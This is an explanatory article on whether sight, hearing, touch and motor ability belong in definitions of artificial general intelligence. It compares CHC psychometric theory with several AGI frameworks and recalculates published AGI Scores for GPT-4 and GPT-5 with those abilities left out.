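# Whether perception, hearing and motor ability belong in a definition of artificial general intelligence

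## What counts as perception, motor ability and general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities or tasks. Hardly anyone disputes that this range includes reasoning, memory and knowledge, but definitions differ on what else it includes. Some authors also count seeing, hearing and the control of movement as parts of general intelligence, while others treat them as ways of getting information into and out of it. Authors who take their list of abilities from psychology usually use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among test scores.

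Suppose an AI system takes in and produces only text. It proves theorems that professional mathematicians have failed to prove and explains the proofs, but it cannot look at a photograph, listen to a voice or open a door. One could describe it as generally intelligent but without the equipment to see, hear or move, since a mathematician who goes blind is no less intelligent. One could also describe it as missing part of general intelligence, because people work out a good deal by looking, listening and handling things, and the system can do none of this. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the choice between them depends on what one means by perception, motor ability and general intelligence.

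A text-only model takes in and produces only text. A multimodal model also handles images, sound, video or actions. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. An embodied system has a body that senses and acts in a physical environment, though some authors also count a simulated body in a simulated environment. A multimodal model does not need a body. For example, a program that describes photographs can run in a data centre.

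### From test scores to abilities

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others too, so the correlations between tests are nearly all positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the main statistical method they use to try to explain it is factor analysis. An analyst gives many tests to many people, computes the correlation between every pair of tests, and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that would reproduce those correlations. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are connected, and it normally lies between 0 and 1.

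In an invented example, two tests of spatial ability load 0.7 and 0.6 on a general factor. If nothing else connected them, their correlation would be the product of the loadings, 0.42. The analyst observes 0.58, which leaves 0.16 unexplained. If other spatial tests show a similar unexplained correlation with these two, and vocabulary tests do not, the analyst adds a spatial factor. Assuming the two factors are uncorrelated, a loading of 0.4 on the spatial factor for each test accounts for the difference, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

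CHC theory arranges mental abilities on three levels. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, such as recognising an incomplete picture quickly. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) or visual processing, each covering several narrow ones. The top level is the general factor, g, which is what people's scores on different mental tests have in common statistically. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD on human ability taxonomies, says g accounts for 30 to 70% of the variation between people.

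The three psychologists for whom Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named never agreed about g, the general factor at the top of its hierarchy. John Carroll accepted g and John Horn rejected it, while Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities to a single one. For this reason, McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recommends that psychologists speak of CHC theories in the plural, and recalls that even Carroll allowed that g might be a "mathematical artifact". In 1916 Godfrey Thomson had already used throws of dice to generate artificial test scores and shown that many independent factors could produce the pattern that others took as proof of a general one. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, compare g with the horsepower of a car, which is a useful index of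 how the fuel, ignition and cooling systems work together but is not a separate part of the engine.

The "general" in AGI therefore means something different from the "general" in g. In AGI it refers to how much of the human range a system covers. The general factor, g, describes how people differ, and factor analysis can work only on differences. If everyone in a sample could recognise a cup equally well, scores on a cup-recognition test would not vary, so they would correlate with nothing and contribute nothing to g, even if ordinary thinking depends heavily on recognising objects.

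The results of a factor analysis also depend on which tests people take. McGrew and Carroll analysed the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, and McGrew finished the work in 2022. The final model had a large general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and ten broad factors, including visual processing and auditory processing. It had no broad factors for touch, smell or movement, but none of the tests measured them. An ability's absence from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it lies outside intelligence.

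### The senses and movement in the CHC list

W. Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew have published the standard versions of the CHC list. *The non-Cattell-Horn-Carroll (non-CHC) Model of Ancillary Broad and Narrow Abilities* (Liu and Xie, 2024) sets out the 2012 and 2018 versions, which sort the broad abilities under different headings. The last column of the table below is about the Woodcock-Johnson V, a current American test battery built on CHC theory. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes the battery's contents.

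| Broad ability | Heading in 2012 | Heading in 2018 | Tested in the Woodcock-Johnson V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Domain-independent capacity | Process | Yes |
| Short-term or working memory | Domain-independent capacity | Process | Yes |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Domain-independent capacity | Split into learning efficiency (process) and retrieval fluency (speed and fluency) | Yes, both |
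| Comprehension-knowledge | Acquired knowledge | Knowledge | Yes |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Acquired knowledge | Knowledge | No |
| Reading and writing | Acquired knowledge | Knowledge | Yes, as achievement |
| Quantitative knowledge | Acquired knowledge | Knowledge | Yes, as achievement |
| Processing speed | General speed | Speed and fluency | Yes |
| Reaction and decision speed | General speed | Speed and fluency | No |
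| Psychomotor speed | General speed | Other and tentative | No |
| Visual processing | Sensory-motor | Process | Yes |
| Auditory processing | Sensory-motor | Process | Optional tests only |
| Olfactory abilities (smell) | Sensory-motor | Other and tentative | No |
| Tactile abilities (touch) | Sensory-motor | Other and tentative | No |
| Kinesthetic abilities | Sensory-motor | Other and tentative | No |
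| Psychomotor abilities | Sensory-motor | Other and tentative | No |
| Emotional intelligence | Not listed | Other and tentative | No |

In 2012, Schneider and McGrew grouped vision and hearing with smell, touch and movement under the heading "Sensory-Motor Domain-Specific Abilities". A domain-specific ability works on one kind of material, whereas fluid reasoning works on any. According to a summary that McGrew quotes, Raymond Cattell had earlier distinguished general capacities, which limit the working of the whole brain, from "provincial powers corresponding to sensory and motor domains", including visual, auditory, tactile and cerebellar powers.

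In 2018 the same two authors moved vision and hearing into a group called "Intelligence as Process", with fluid reasoning, working memory and learning. They left smell, touch and the movement abilities in a residual category of tentatively identified domains. They also proposed dividing visual processing into large-scale navigation and small-scale spatial ability. Anyone who borrows the theory for a definition of AGI will therefore find visual processing grouped with smell in the 2012 version but with reasoning in the 2018 version. McGrew's own 2023 proposal concerned the theory's name and the standing of g.

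The distinction between sensing and moving is also unclear. The 2012 table lists kinesthetic abilities in its motor column, but Liu and Xie define them as detecting and processing information in proprioceptive sensations, the feeling of where one's limbs are. By that definition they are a sense, though one that skilled movement relies on.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted domains inspired by CHC into a ten-part framework for evaluating AI systems (noted briefly in Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*).

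### What IQ tests measure and leave out

The first modern mental tests were largely tests of the senses. In 1890 James McKeen Cattell (no relation to the theory's Raymond Cattell) and Francis Galton proposed to assess mental ability by simple perceptual tasks, reaction times and memory for letters. As McFarland (2019) recounts in *General and Specific Mental Abilities*, Clark Wissler correlated such scores for Columbia University students in 1901, found that they were only weakly related to one another and to academic standing, and concluded that they had no practical value. Psychologists largely accepted his conclusion. However, Wissler used "significant" in its everyday sense, and McFarland calculates that one of the correlations he dismissed, 0.21 among 159 students, would pass a modern significance test.

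Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted to find out whether a young child could follow normal lessons or needed a special class. They kept the tasks that helped them do this, and succeeded with ones that called for judgement and reasoning. Later IQ tests descend from theirs. There is little reason to include balance or touch in a test that predicts how a child will do in lessons, so their omission reflects what schools needed to know at least as much as any theory of intelligence.

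The Woodcock-Johnson V counts visual processing, but not auditory processing, toward its overall score for general intellectual ability. Its cognitive battery covers seven broad abilities, including visual processing. The overall score comes from eight equally weighted tests, one of which, Spatial Relations, measures visual processing. The previous edition's overall score also included an auditory test, but the new edition moved auditory processing to a library of optional tests. LaForte and colleagues explain that Carroll had found auditory processing to be one of the least robust broad abilities, and that it remains one of the least studied. Users had also complained that including it "deflated" the general scores of people with low auditory ability.

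The complaint that a low auditory score deflates the general score assumes that auditory processing is not properly part of general ability. If it is, the lower total is correct. The document gives no independent argument for this assumption, though weak factor-analytic support is a fair reason for caution about counting auditory processing as part of general ability.

Riverside Insights' *Measurement Invariance of the WJ V* (2025) lists ten broad abilities that the whole WJ V system measures, counting the optional and achievement tests. Touch, smell, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities are not among them. The other main batteries are narrower. The fifth edition of the Wechsler scale for children has indexes for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative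 reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Neither gives a score for auditory processing or motor ability.

People still need eyes, ears and hands to take these tests, whether to listen to questions, tap a screen or arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern while being timed. Examiners mostly treat these abilities as a means of taking the test and try to keep them from affecting the score. During the First World War, American army psychologists wrote one test, Alpha, for recruits who could read and write English and another, Beta, for those who could not, because a recruit's score on questions he could not read would not measure his reasoning. The text-only theorem prover raises the same difficulty, since a zero on a picture test may mean that it lacks the ability being tested or only that no camera was connected to it.

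### Layers of perception and movement

"Perception" covers at least four things. When a sofa stands in front of a doorway, a sensor, such as an eye or a camera, registers the light. Low-level processing then finds edges, colours, depths and separate surfaces. Recognition identifies one group of surfaces as a sofa and another as a doorway. Reasoning about what is perceived works out whether the sofa would fit through the doorway if the movers stood it on end. Hearing has the same four parts: an ear or microphone registers sound, low-level processing separates the sounds, recognition identifies words, and reasoning works out what the sounds imply.

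A machine can have some of these layers without the others. It may have an excellent camera and fail to recognise the sofa. A text-only model has no camera, but if somebody types in the dimensions, it can attempt the last step, the part of the problem most like an IQ test.

When CHC theorists speak of visual and auditory processing, they mean the higher levels of processing rather than sharp eyes or ears. Test developers have moved further towards complex processing. For the Woodcock-Johnson V, they dropped a test of picture recognition and kept two of spatial manipulation, Spatial Relations and Block Rotation, with harder items, partly because Schneider and McGrew had suggested that existing visual tests measured only "threshold" abilities and missed complex visual thought. The analysis of 46 tests gives some support to separating the two kinds of test. The two spatial tests defined the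 visual factor, while Picture Recognition and Visual Closure loaded weakly (0.23 and 0.16) on a factor for learning and long-term memory. One explanation McGrew offers for these results, only as a hypothesis, is that the brain has separate pathways for recognising things and for guiding action by sight.

Psychologists disagree about which mental processes count as cognitive. McFarland once asked an eminent cognitive psychologist where cognition began and was told "at the retina". McFarland objects that the word means nothing if it covers every aspect of mental life, and would instead call processes perceptual if they belong to one sense, motor if they belong to one kind of output, and cognitive only if they involve thought as opposed to automatic processing. Most of the sofa example is easy to classify this way. Spatial reasoning is harder because it is plainly thought, but the usual tests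 of it involve thinking about things seen. Practice also blurs the boundary between perception and thought, since a radiologist may see at a glance a tumour that a student has to find by reasoning.

Movement has three comparable layers. When a sofa is being moved, the hardware is the arm or gripper, with its reach and strength. Control keeps the grip firm and the load balanced through constant correction. Planning determines which end goes first and where to turn the sofa. The CHC category of psychomotor abilities covers both hardware and control, because Liu and Xie define it as performing skilled movements with precision, coordination or strength, and strength depends largely on muscle. Planning belongs elsewhere in the scheme. McGrew assigns the Planning test from an earlier Woodcock-Johnson battery to visual processing. A definition of AGI that leaves out motor ability may therefore still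 require a system to plan movements for something else to carry out.

### Three meanings of "required"

The claim that general intelligence requires senses or a body can also mean three things. A constitutive requirement is part of what general intelligence is. If visual processing is one of the abilities that make up general intelligence, a system without it falls short by definition, as an athlete who cannot throw falls short in the decathlon. A developmental requirement is something needed to acquire general intelligence. Perhaps an infant has to handle objects to learn that they are solid and stay put when out of sight, but an adult who later loses the use of both hands keeps that knowledge. A practical requirement is something needed for certain tasks. Under any view of intelligence, replacing a burst pipe takes hands of some kind.

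An author can accept one of these kinds of requirement and reject the rest. For example, one can consistently hold that a model must learn from images to understand space, and that the same model would still be generally intelligent with its camera disconnected. Evidence for one kind of requirement does not establish another, but many arguments about embodiment switch from one kind to another.

Practical requirements turn into constitutive ones when an author defines AGI by tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, contrasts task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does particular jobs, with ability-oriented evaluation, which looks for what it can do or learn to do on problems it has not met before. Hernández-Orallo considers the second kind appropriate for general systems. The formula for average performance on a set of tasks makes the difficulty with the first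 kind visible:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected result on that task. The sum runs over all the tasks in M. The test designer chooses M and the weights. If results run from 0 to 1 and tasks that require eyes, ears or hands carry a fifth of the weight, the theorem prover scores at most 0.8, even if it is perfect at everything else. Hernández-Orallo also describes scoring by the worst result instead of the average, which would give the prover 0. The prover can score 1 if the tasks that require eyes, ears or hands are removed from M.

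## Which definitions of AGI include sight, hearing and movement?

Whether the text-only theorem prover counts as AGI depends on the definition. The definition with the most detailed tests requires sight and hearing but not touch or movement. Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of its first AGI framework, in 2023, but listed motor control as an ability in its second, in 2026. OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do and doesn't list specific abilities.

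### A definition built on CHC theory

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew and 30 others, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides general intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10% of an AGI Score. Two of them are visual processing and auditory processing. The other eight are speed, mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, working memory, on-the-spot reasoning, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they take no position on which abilities matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable. Only a score of 100% signifies AGI, so a system that cannot process images or sound falls short however well it does at everything else.

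The visual and auditory domains consist of nine skills.

| Domain | Skill | Weight | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Perception | 4% | Recognise objects, describe images and short clips, and notice what is odd or missing |
| Visual | Generation | 3% | Produce simple images, complicated images and short videos |
| Visual | Reasoning | 2% | Rotate and fold shapes mentally, identify incomplete pictures, read charts |
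| Visual | Spatial scanning | 1% | Find a path through a maze, count the people in a picture, connect dots |
| Auditory | Speech recognition | 4% | Transcribe clear speech (2%) and noisy speech (2%) as accurately as people do |
| Auditory | Voice | 3% | Speak naturally (2%) and converse without long delays or interruptions (1%) |
| Auditory | Phonetic coding | 1% | Separate and blend speech sounds, for example by saying "glint" without the "l" |
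| Auditory | Rhythmic ability | 1% | Repeat, continue and compare rhythms |
| Auditory | Musical judgment | 1% | Tell which of two notes is higher or which chord clashes |

Most of these skills have a counterpart among CHC's narrow abilities. Visual generation and voice fit less well because they concern what a system produces. Hendrycks and colleagues relate visual generation to the CHC ability called imagery and count a machine's picture as a proxy for imagination, though they acknowledge that a machine computes a picture directly, whereas a person imagines it or draws it with tools. They name no CHC counterpart for voice. People need trained muscles to speak or draw, so the definition gives credit for some things that people do by moving, provided that a machine can do them without moving.

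The AGI Score excludes touch and motor skill because it is meant to measure a mind, not its sensors or actuators (the parts that move). The 2012 CHC list puts vision and hearing in the same sensory-motor group as touch and motor skill, but the 2018 list separates them, as the AGI Score does.

The 2018 list is a better explanation for the exclusion of touch than the stated reason. An interest in minds would not by itself rule out touch, because recognising a key in one's pocket by feel takes more than a good sensor, just as recognising it by sight does. Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute kinesthetic abilities to alternative frameworks such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, although both versions of the CHC list include these abilities.

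The test still includes some aspects of movement. One visual reasoning item shows a suitcase with several coloured lines on it and asks which line the zip should follow, so the system has to plan a movement but not carry it out. The speed domain also gives 1% for "pointer fluency", such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds. The paper relates this to a CHC ability called movement time, but lets the system use a virtual mouse because an AGI might not have a body.

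### Images and sound outside the visual and auditory domains

Even without its visual and auditory domains, the AGI Score would still test sight and hearing, because most of the other domains also use images and sound. In working memory, for example, text accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points, while visual tasks account for 4 and auditory tasks for 2. For the visual tasks, the system has to remember a set of pictures, edit an image as instructed, watch a video of a kitchen and work out where the stove would be if one faced the window, and answer questions about a film up to three hours long. The auditory tasks include recognising a sound effect from an earlier set and repeating a sentence in a deeper voice.

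The last 2 points are for combining modalities, which two tasks test. In one, the system must remember which picture went with which word. In the other, the dual n-back test, it follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds and reports whenever an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier.

Tests of long-term memory storage take place in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system has to recall the names that go with faces and voices, recall the gist of a film and reproduce the layout of a diagram. For long-term retrieval, it has to name the objects in a slideshow quickly and sketch as many different designs as it can in a minute.

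The speed domain is more mixed. Some items use only text, such as choosing the larger of two numbers, while others require the system to react to a blue flash in a video or pick the angriest of several voices. On-the-spot reasoning includes Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the rule behind a pattern and supplies the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues give 2% for solving these from a verbal description and 2% for solving them as pictures, to avoid favouring either modality.

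### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI", the level they think is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive (meaning "non-physical") tasks. They think the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but that AGI does not require it.

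The framework is much less definite about sight and hearing. Morris and colleagues leave the set of tasks open. They suggest that a future benchmark should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, among other things, and that it might borrow categories from psychologists' tests. A system has to do well on most tasks but not all, so a text-only model could qualify if few enough of them required sight or hearing. Their examples of "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, include Llama 2, a text-only model.

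*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI definitions, calls the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained and puzzling. It argues that physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than other tasks, and that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement. "Unexplained" is a little too strong, because Morris and colleagues point out that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. But these points only cite precedent and describe the state of robotics. If anything, a gap between machines and people is a reason to test for an ability. Morris and colleagues also accept that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world, but they treat this as a possible requirement for developing AGI, not as part of its definition.

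DeepMind's second framework, unlike its 2023 one, is not limited to non-physical abilities. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. To compare a system with people, evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who had completed secondary school.

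The framework's perception category includes lower-level abilities than CHC theorists mean by visual and auditory processing. The visual abilities range from detecting brightness, edges, colour, depth, motion and simple shapes to recognising objects, counting them and understanding scenes. The auditory abilities range from detecting loudness and pitch to following speech and working out what is happening from its sounds. The category also includes combining information from different senses. The framework leaves out touch, smell and the sense of temperature for now. Burnell and colleagues think these senses could help a system that cooks or works in a factory, but consider their importance for intelligent behaviour unclear.

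The framework also treats text as a separate modality. People can read only through another sense, usually sight, or touch in the case of braille. A language model receives text as tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception, though an imperfect one, since models have trouble with spelling and small changes to a text can cause them to make mistakes. Because people have no equivalent, Burnell and colleagues compare how well a person who sees a text on a page and a model that receives it directly understand it. An AGI should understand the text at least as well as the person does. They call the model's task an "easier" version of reading because the model does not have to find letters and words in an image. A model could therefore pass by understanding a typed contract even if it could not read a photograph of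 that contract, because reading from an image counts as visual perception.

In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues add that "A system may not need to perceive all modalities to behave intelligently", although each extra one would probably help. This is in tension with their view that a system has a significant cognitive weakness if it scores below the human median on any of ten faculties, which include perception. A text-only model might do very well on text perception and score zero on sight and hearing. Whether its overall perception score then falls below the median depends on how evaluators combine the results, which Burnell and colleagues leave open.

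The taxonomy places movement under generation, the ability to produce outputs, which include text, audio, actions and internal thoughts. Actions include computer control, tool use and motor control (of a body or a robot's actuators). Generation covers carrying out an action, while deciding which action to attempt belongs to reasoning and planning. The sofa movers' steady grip would therefore count as generation, and their choice of which end goes first as reasoning and planning. The taxonomy lists abilities that a generally intelligent system should have, and its footnote about modalities applies only to inputs, which suggests that an AGI needs motor control. However, the entry on motor control is a single line, while speech generation has five sub-abilities.

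*A Definition of AGI* awards up to 3% of the AGI Score for generating images. But Burnell and colleagues have no category for image generation among the outputs, and mention it, along with perception by laser scanner, as something that AI systems can do and people cannot.

The two also disagree about speed. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good problem-solving strategy saves time, and that a self-driving car has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. But they don't treat it as a separate faculty, because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it on the tests of every faculty instead. Their framework does include motor control, although one could object to that on similar grounds, since how well a robot moves depends partly on its motors.

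DeepMind also launched a competition for new tests to go with the framework. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced that the competition would cover learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. Perception and generation were left out for that reason, so their absence has no bearing on whether they belong in the definition.

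### Economic definitions and physical tests

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" for systems that are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sight, hearing and movement count only so far as that work needs them, and because the definition requires only "most" work, a system might qualify without them. For example, if jobs that require manual work on site made up 40% of the value of all work, a system that outperformed people at everything else would be AGI even if it could do none of those jobs, but it would not be if they made up 60%. The answer could also change if work were measured by hours instead of wages.

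Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, because a company may put off work that it still expects to need. It is also unclear how much the definition still matters to OpenAI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives AGI less prominence than it had in the charter.

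A few authors require physical action. In 2010 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed what became known as the coffee test. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes it, a machine has to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Morris and colleagues list five tests for AGI that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later proposed: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Understanding a film requires sight and hearing, and cooking requires a body. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which does not require a body.

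Roboticists tend to add an adjective to "AGI", which would be redundant if everyone already took the term to include a body. *Physical AI* (2026) defines the goal of physical AGI as a system that acts effectively across different tasks, environments and bodies, and that learns new skills without anyone redesigning it for each task. A robot that only folds laundry would not qualify, even if it did so perfectly, nor would one that can do many tasks but only with the arm it trained on. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) has a five-level roadmap modelled partly on the levels of autonomous driving and on earlier levels of AGI. Robots at the top level would understand physical laws and human emotions and process every modality in real time.

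### The OECD's indicators

The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published AI Capability Indicators to help policy makers compare AI with people. The indicators do not define AGI, but designing them also required deciding which abilities to include. Six of the nine scales cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three, for vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern seeing or acting in the physical world. Each scale has five levels, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

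Systems reach higher levels on the vision scale as they deal with more kinds of scene, more variation in lighting and appearance, and more tasks. Manipulation means handling objects, from moving cereal boxes between fixed positions at level 1 to helping a person dress at level 5. Robotic intelligence is the ability of a robot working on its own to coordinate perception, movement, language and problem solving. Its top level includes home assistance for people with disabilities.

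Hearing has no scale of its own. Speech comes under the language scale, where a level 1 system handles only text, a level 2 system handles two modalities and a level 4 system handles all of them. Other sounds, such as a smoke alarm or a failing engine, have no obvious place. Smell also has no scale, and touch comes under manipulation as one of the senses that guide a robot's grip.

The OECD also brings the body into its scales for social interaction and metacognition, which might seem purely mental. It treats embodiment as one dimension of social interaction, because people normally deal with one another in person, and lists ChatGPT's lack of a body as a limitation. One of its examples for metacognition is a robot that has to look up or experiment to find out how an unfamiliar door handle works. The OECD's ratings of particular systems date from November 2024 and are well out of date, but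 this does not affect its choice of scales.

### A definition that names no modality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a more abstract approach in 2007. They defined universal intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the system's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The sum covers all environments that a program could reproduce and in which the total reward stays between 0 and 1.

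The formula has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's average over tasks, but the test designer doesn't choose the tasks or their weights. Simpler environments get more weight, and an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Nobody can calculate a system's exact score, because there is no general method for finding K, the length of the shortest program.

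Observations and actions in Legg and Hutter's definition are strings of symbols. A photograph, a sentence and the angles of a robot's joints differ only in how the symbols are arranged, so there is no separate requirement to see, hear or move. But the definition doesn't especially favour text-only models, because a model that could understand only English text would fail in the many environments whose observations follow other patterns. The AI researcher François Chollet also doesn't specify a modality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes his definition, in which AGI is a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

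### How purpose affects scope

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from what they call Replacement AI, which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so make human labour obsolete. Physical tasks count towards Replacement AI but not AGI, so a system could score 100% as an AGI while hospitals still needed people to lift patients and change dressings. Those tasks are irrelevant to someone asking whether a machine has a mind like a person's, but they matter to someone forecasting hospital employment, who would learn little from a system's sense of rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't equate AGI with profit, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

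The OECD's purpose similarly explains its scales, since a government planning for the effects of AI on care work or construction needs to know what robots can do. The OECD has since used the same nine domains to compare AI with the requirements of occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD does not present this comparison as a forecast of job losses, because these also depend on costs, regulation and how quickly employers adopt the technology. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, and a list of human senses would have defeated that purpose.

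Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. share the purpose of describing cognition by comparison with people, but they disagree about motor control, speed and image generation, perhaps partly because they used different sources. Hendrycks et al. adapted CHC theory, in which speed has a firmer place than movement. Burnell et al. drew more widely on research into human cognition, and one of their ten faculties covers outputs of every kind, including movements.

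Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups AGI definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing labour or matching a psychological profile, and argues that test results alone cannot decide between them. For example, a robot's ability to cook in any kitchen would satisfy Marcus's third test but would not raise its AGI Score. Aguilera Briones also recommends recording who wrote a definition and who gains from it. A company that sells language models has an interest in leaving robots out, though Aguilera Briones accepts that a self-interested definition is not necessarily wrong.

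In the table below, "open" means that the definition neither requires the ability by name nor rules it out.

| Definition or framework | Main purpose | Sight | Hearing | Touch and smell | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Describe human-level cognition | Included: 10%, plus items in other domains | Included: 10%, plus items in other domains | Touch excluded; smell absent | Excluded, apart from a virtual mouse |
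| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Measure progress against human cognition | Included, but perhaps not essential | Included, but perhaps not essential | Omitted for now | Included under generation |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Classify systems on the way to AGI | Open | Open | Open | Not required |
| AI Capability Indicators (OECD) | Inform policy | Own scale | Speech only, under language | Touch under manipulation; smell absent | Two scales: manipulation and robotic intelligence |
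| Charter (OpenAI) | State a company's goal | Open: depends on the work | Open: depends on the work | Open: depends on the work | Open: depends on the work |
| Marcus's five tests | Set concrete challenges | Needed for the film and the kitchen | Needed for the film | Open | Needed for the kitchen |
| Physical AGI (*Physical AI*) | Set a goal for robotics | Open: some physical sensing needed | Open: some physical sensing needed | Open: some physical sensing needed | Required, across different bodies |
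| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Measure any possible agent | Open | Open | Open | Open |

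## How much do scores change when these abilities are counted?

The AGI Score is the easiest of these definitions to recalculate because Hendrycks and colleagues published a score out of 10 for each of its ten domains. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
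| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have superseded both. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two, and nobody seems to have published the ten domain scores of a 2026 model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. The figures below therefore show how the choice of abilities affects a score, not how capable current AI is.

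### Leaving out sight and hearing

When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4, it could not perceive or produce images or sound, so it scored 0 of the 20 points for the visual and auditory domains. GPT-5 scored 10. Without these two domains, GPT-4's score rises from 27% to 33.8% (27/80), and GPT-5's rises from 57% to 58.8% (47/80).

GPT-5's score hardly changes because its results for vision and hearing were close to its average. Leaving out vision alone would raise its score to 58.9%. Leaving out hearing alone would lower it to 56.7%, because GPT-5 got 60% of the points for hearing, which was above its average. A change of less than 2 points may not mean much. The definition lists tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and people judge for themselves whether a model can do them, so two graders could easily differ by more than that.

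GPT-5 also earned 4 of its 10 points in the two domains by producing images and speech rather than perceiving them. Someone who regards these as outputs could leave out only the 6 points available for visual generation and voice. GPT-5 would then score 53/94, or 56.4%, and GPT-4 would score 27/94, or 28.7%.

The choice makes more difference to the apparent progress between the two models. GPT-5 leads by 30 points on the full score and by 25 without sight and hearing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) lists GPT-5's main improvements as image support, audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). The visual and auditory domains account for 10 of the 30 points gained, and visual and cross-modal working memory for another 2, which together make up 40% of the measured improvement.

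A text-only score has to leave out the two domains and also 8 of the 10 points for working memory, which depend on images or sound. GPT-4 scored none of these 8 points and GPT-5 scored 2. Removing these points too gives GPT-4 27/72 (37.5%) and GPT-5 45/72 (62.5%). Working memory then counts for 2 points, while each of the other remaining domains counts for 10. Both models got full marks on the textual part of working memory, so scaling that part up to 10 points to restore equal weights raises the scores to 43.8% and 66.3%.

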